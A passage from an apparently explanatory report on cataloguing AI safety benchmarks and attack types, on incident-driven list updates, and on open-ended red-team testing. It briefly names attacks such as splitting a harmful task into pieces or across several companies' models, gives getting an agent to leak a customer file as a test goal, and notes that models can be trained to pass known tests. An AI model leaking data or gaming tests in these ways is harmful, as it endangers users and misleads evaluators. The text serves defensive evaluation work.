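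Adding one column to existing catalogues would provide much of the benefit. Solanke could record whether each of the 195 benchmarks evaluates a single message, a conversation or a user's history, so that anyone could count how many there are of each type. Catalogues should also let one case carry several labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) sorted 16,423 unsafe samples into 15 areas of harm and found that 35% belonged to two or more. Multiple labels make totals harder to interpret, because the categories add up to more than the number of cases, but a single label per case hides the overlap.

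An "other" category gives analysts somewhere to put a case that fits nowhere else, so they don't have to force it into another category or drop it. But they may never look at it again. Iyer and colleagues have no category called "other", but 60 of their 507 types work like one, because each covers at least ten different techniques. The largest, for altered images, contains 126 attacks. They also mention a multi-turn type that groups attacks that share little except how the attacker delivers them. An "other" category is useful only if someone is responsible for reviewing it and splitting it when it grows. Iyer and colleagues have proposed splits for their largest types but left them for a later version.

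Developers can also revise their lists after incidents, as MITRE does when it adds techniques that it has verified in real attacks. This ties the categories to harm that has happened and helps keep out threats that are only interesting to researchers. But it doesn't protect the first victims of a new attack, and the list will have the same biases as the incident record. If an attacker split a task into pieces, a company would also need to describe how the pieces fitted together. If the attacker used models from several companies, those companies would have to pool their records and link accounts, which would reduce users' privacy.

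In open-ended testing, testers receive a goal, such as getting an agent to leak a customer file, and may use any route they can find. They could discover that splitting the task works even without a category for it. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks test only known risks in predetermined ways, while 33 search for new versions of known risks. Only two could reveal risks that nobody had foreseen.

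This kind of testing is expensive, because skilled people have to look for new attacks and then decide whether an unfamiliar result is dangerous. The results are also hard to compare across models. If testers find three serious problems in one model and five in the next, the second model may be less safe, or the testers may have searched more effectively. Fixed benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every model the same test. Developers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by turning each discovery into a fixed test for later models, though they would have to keep some of those tests private so that nobody trains a model to pass them.
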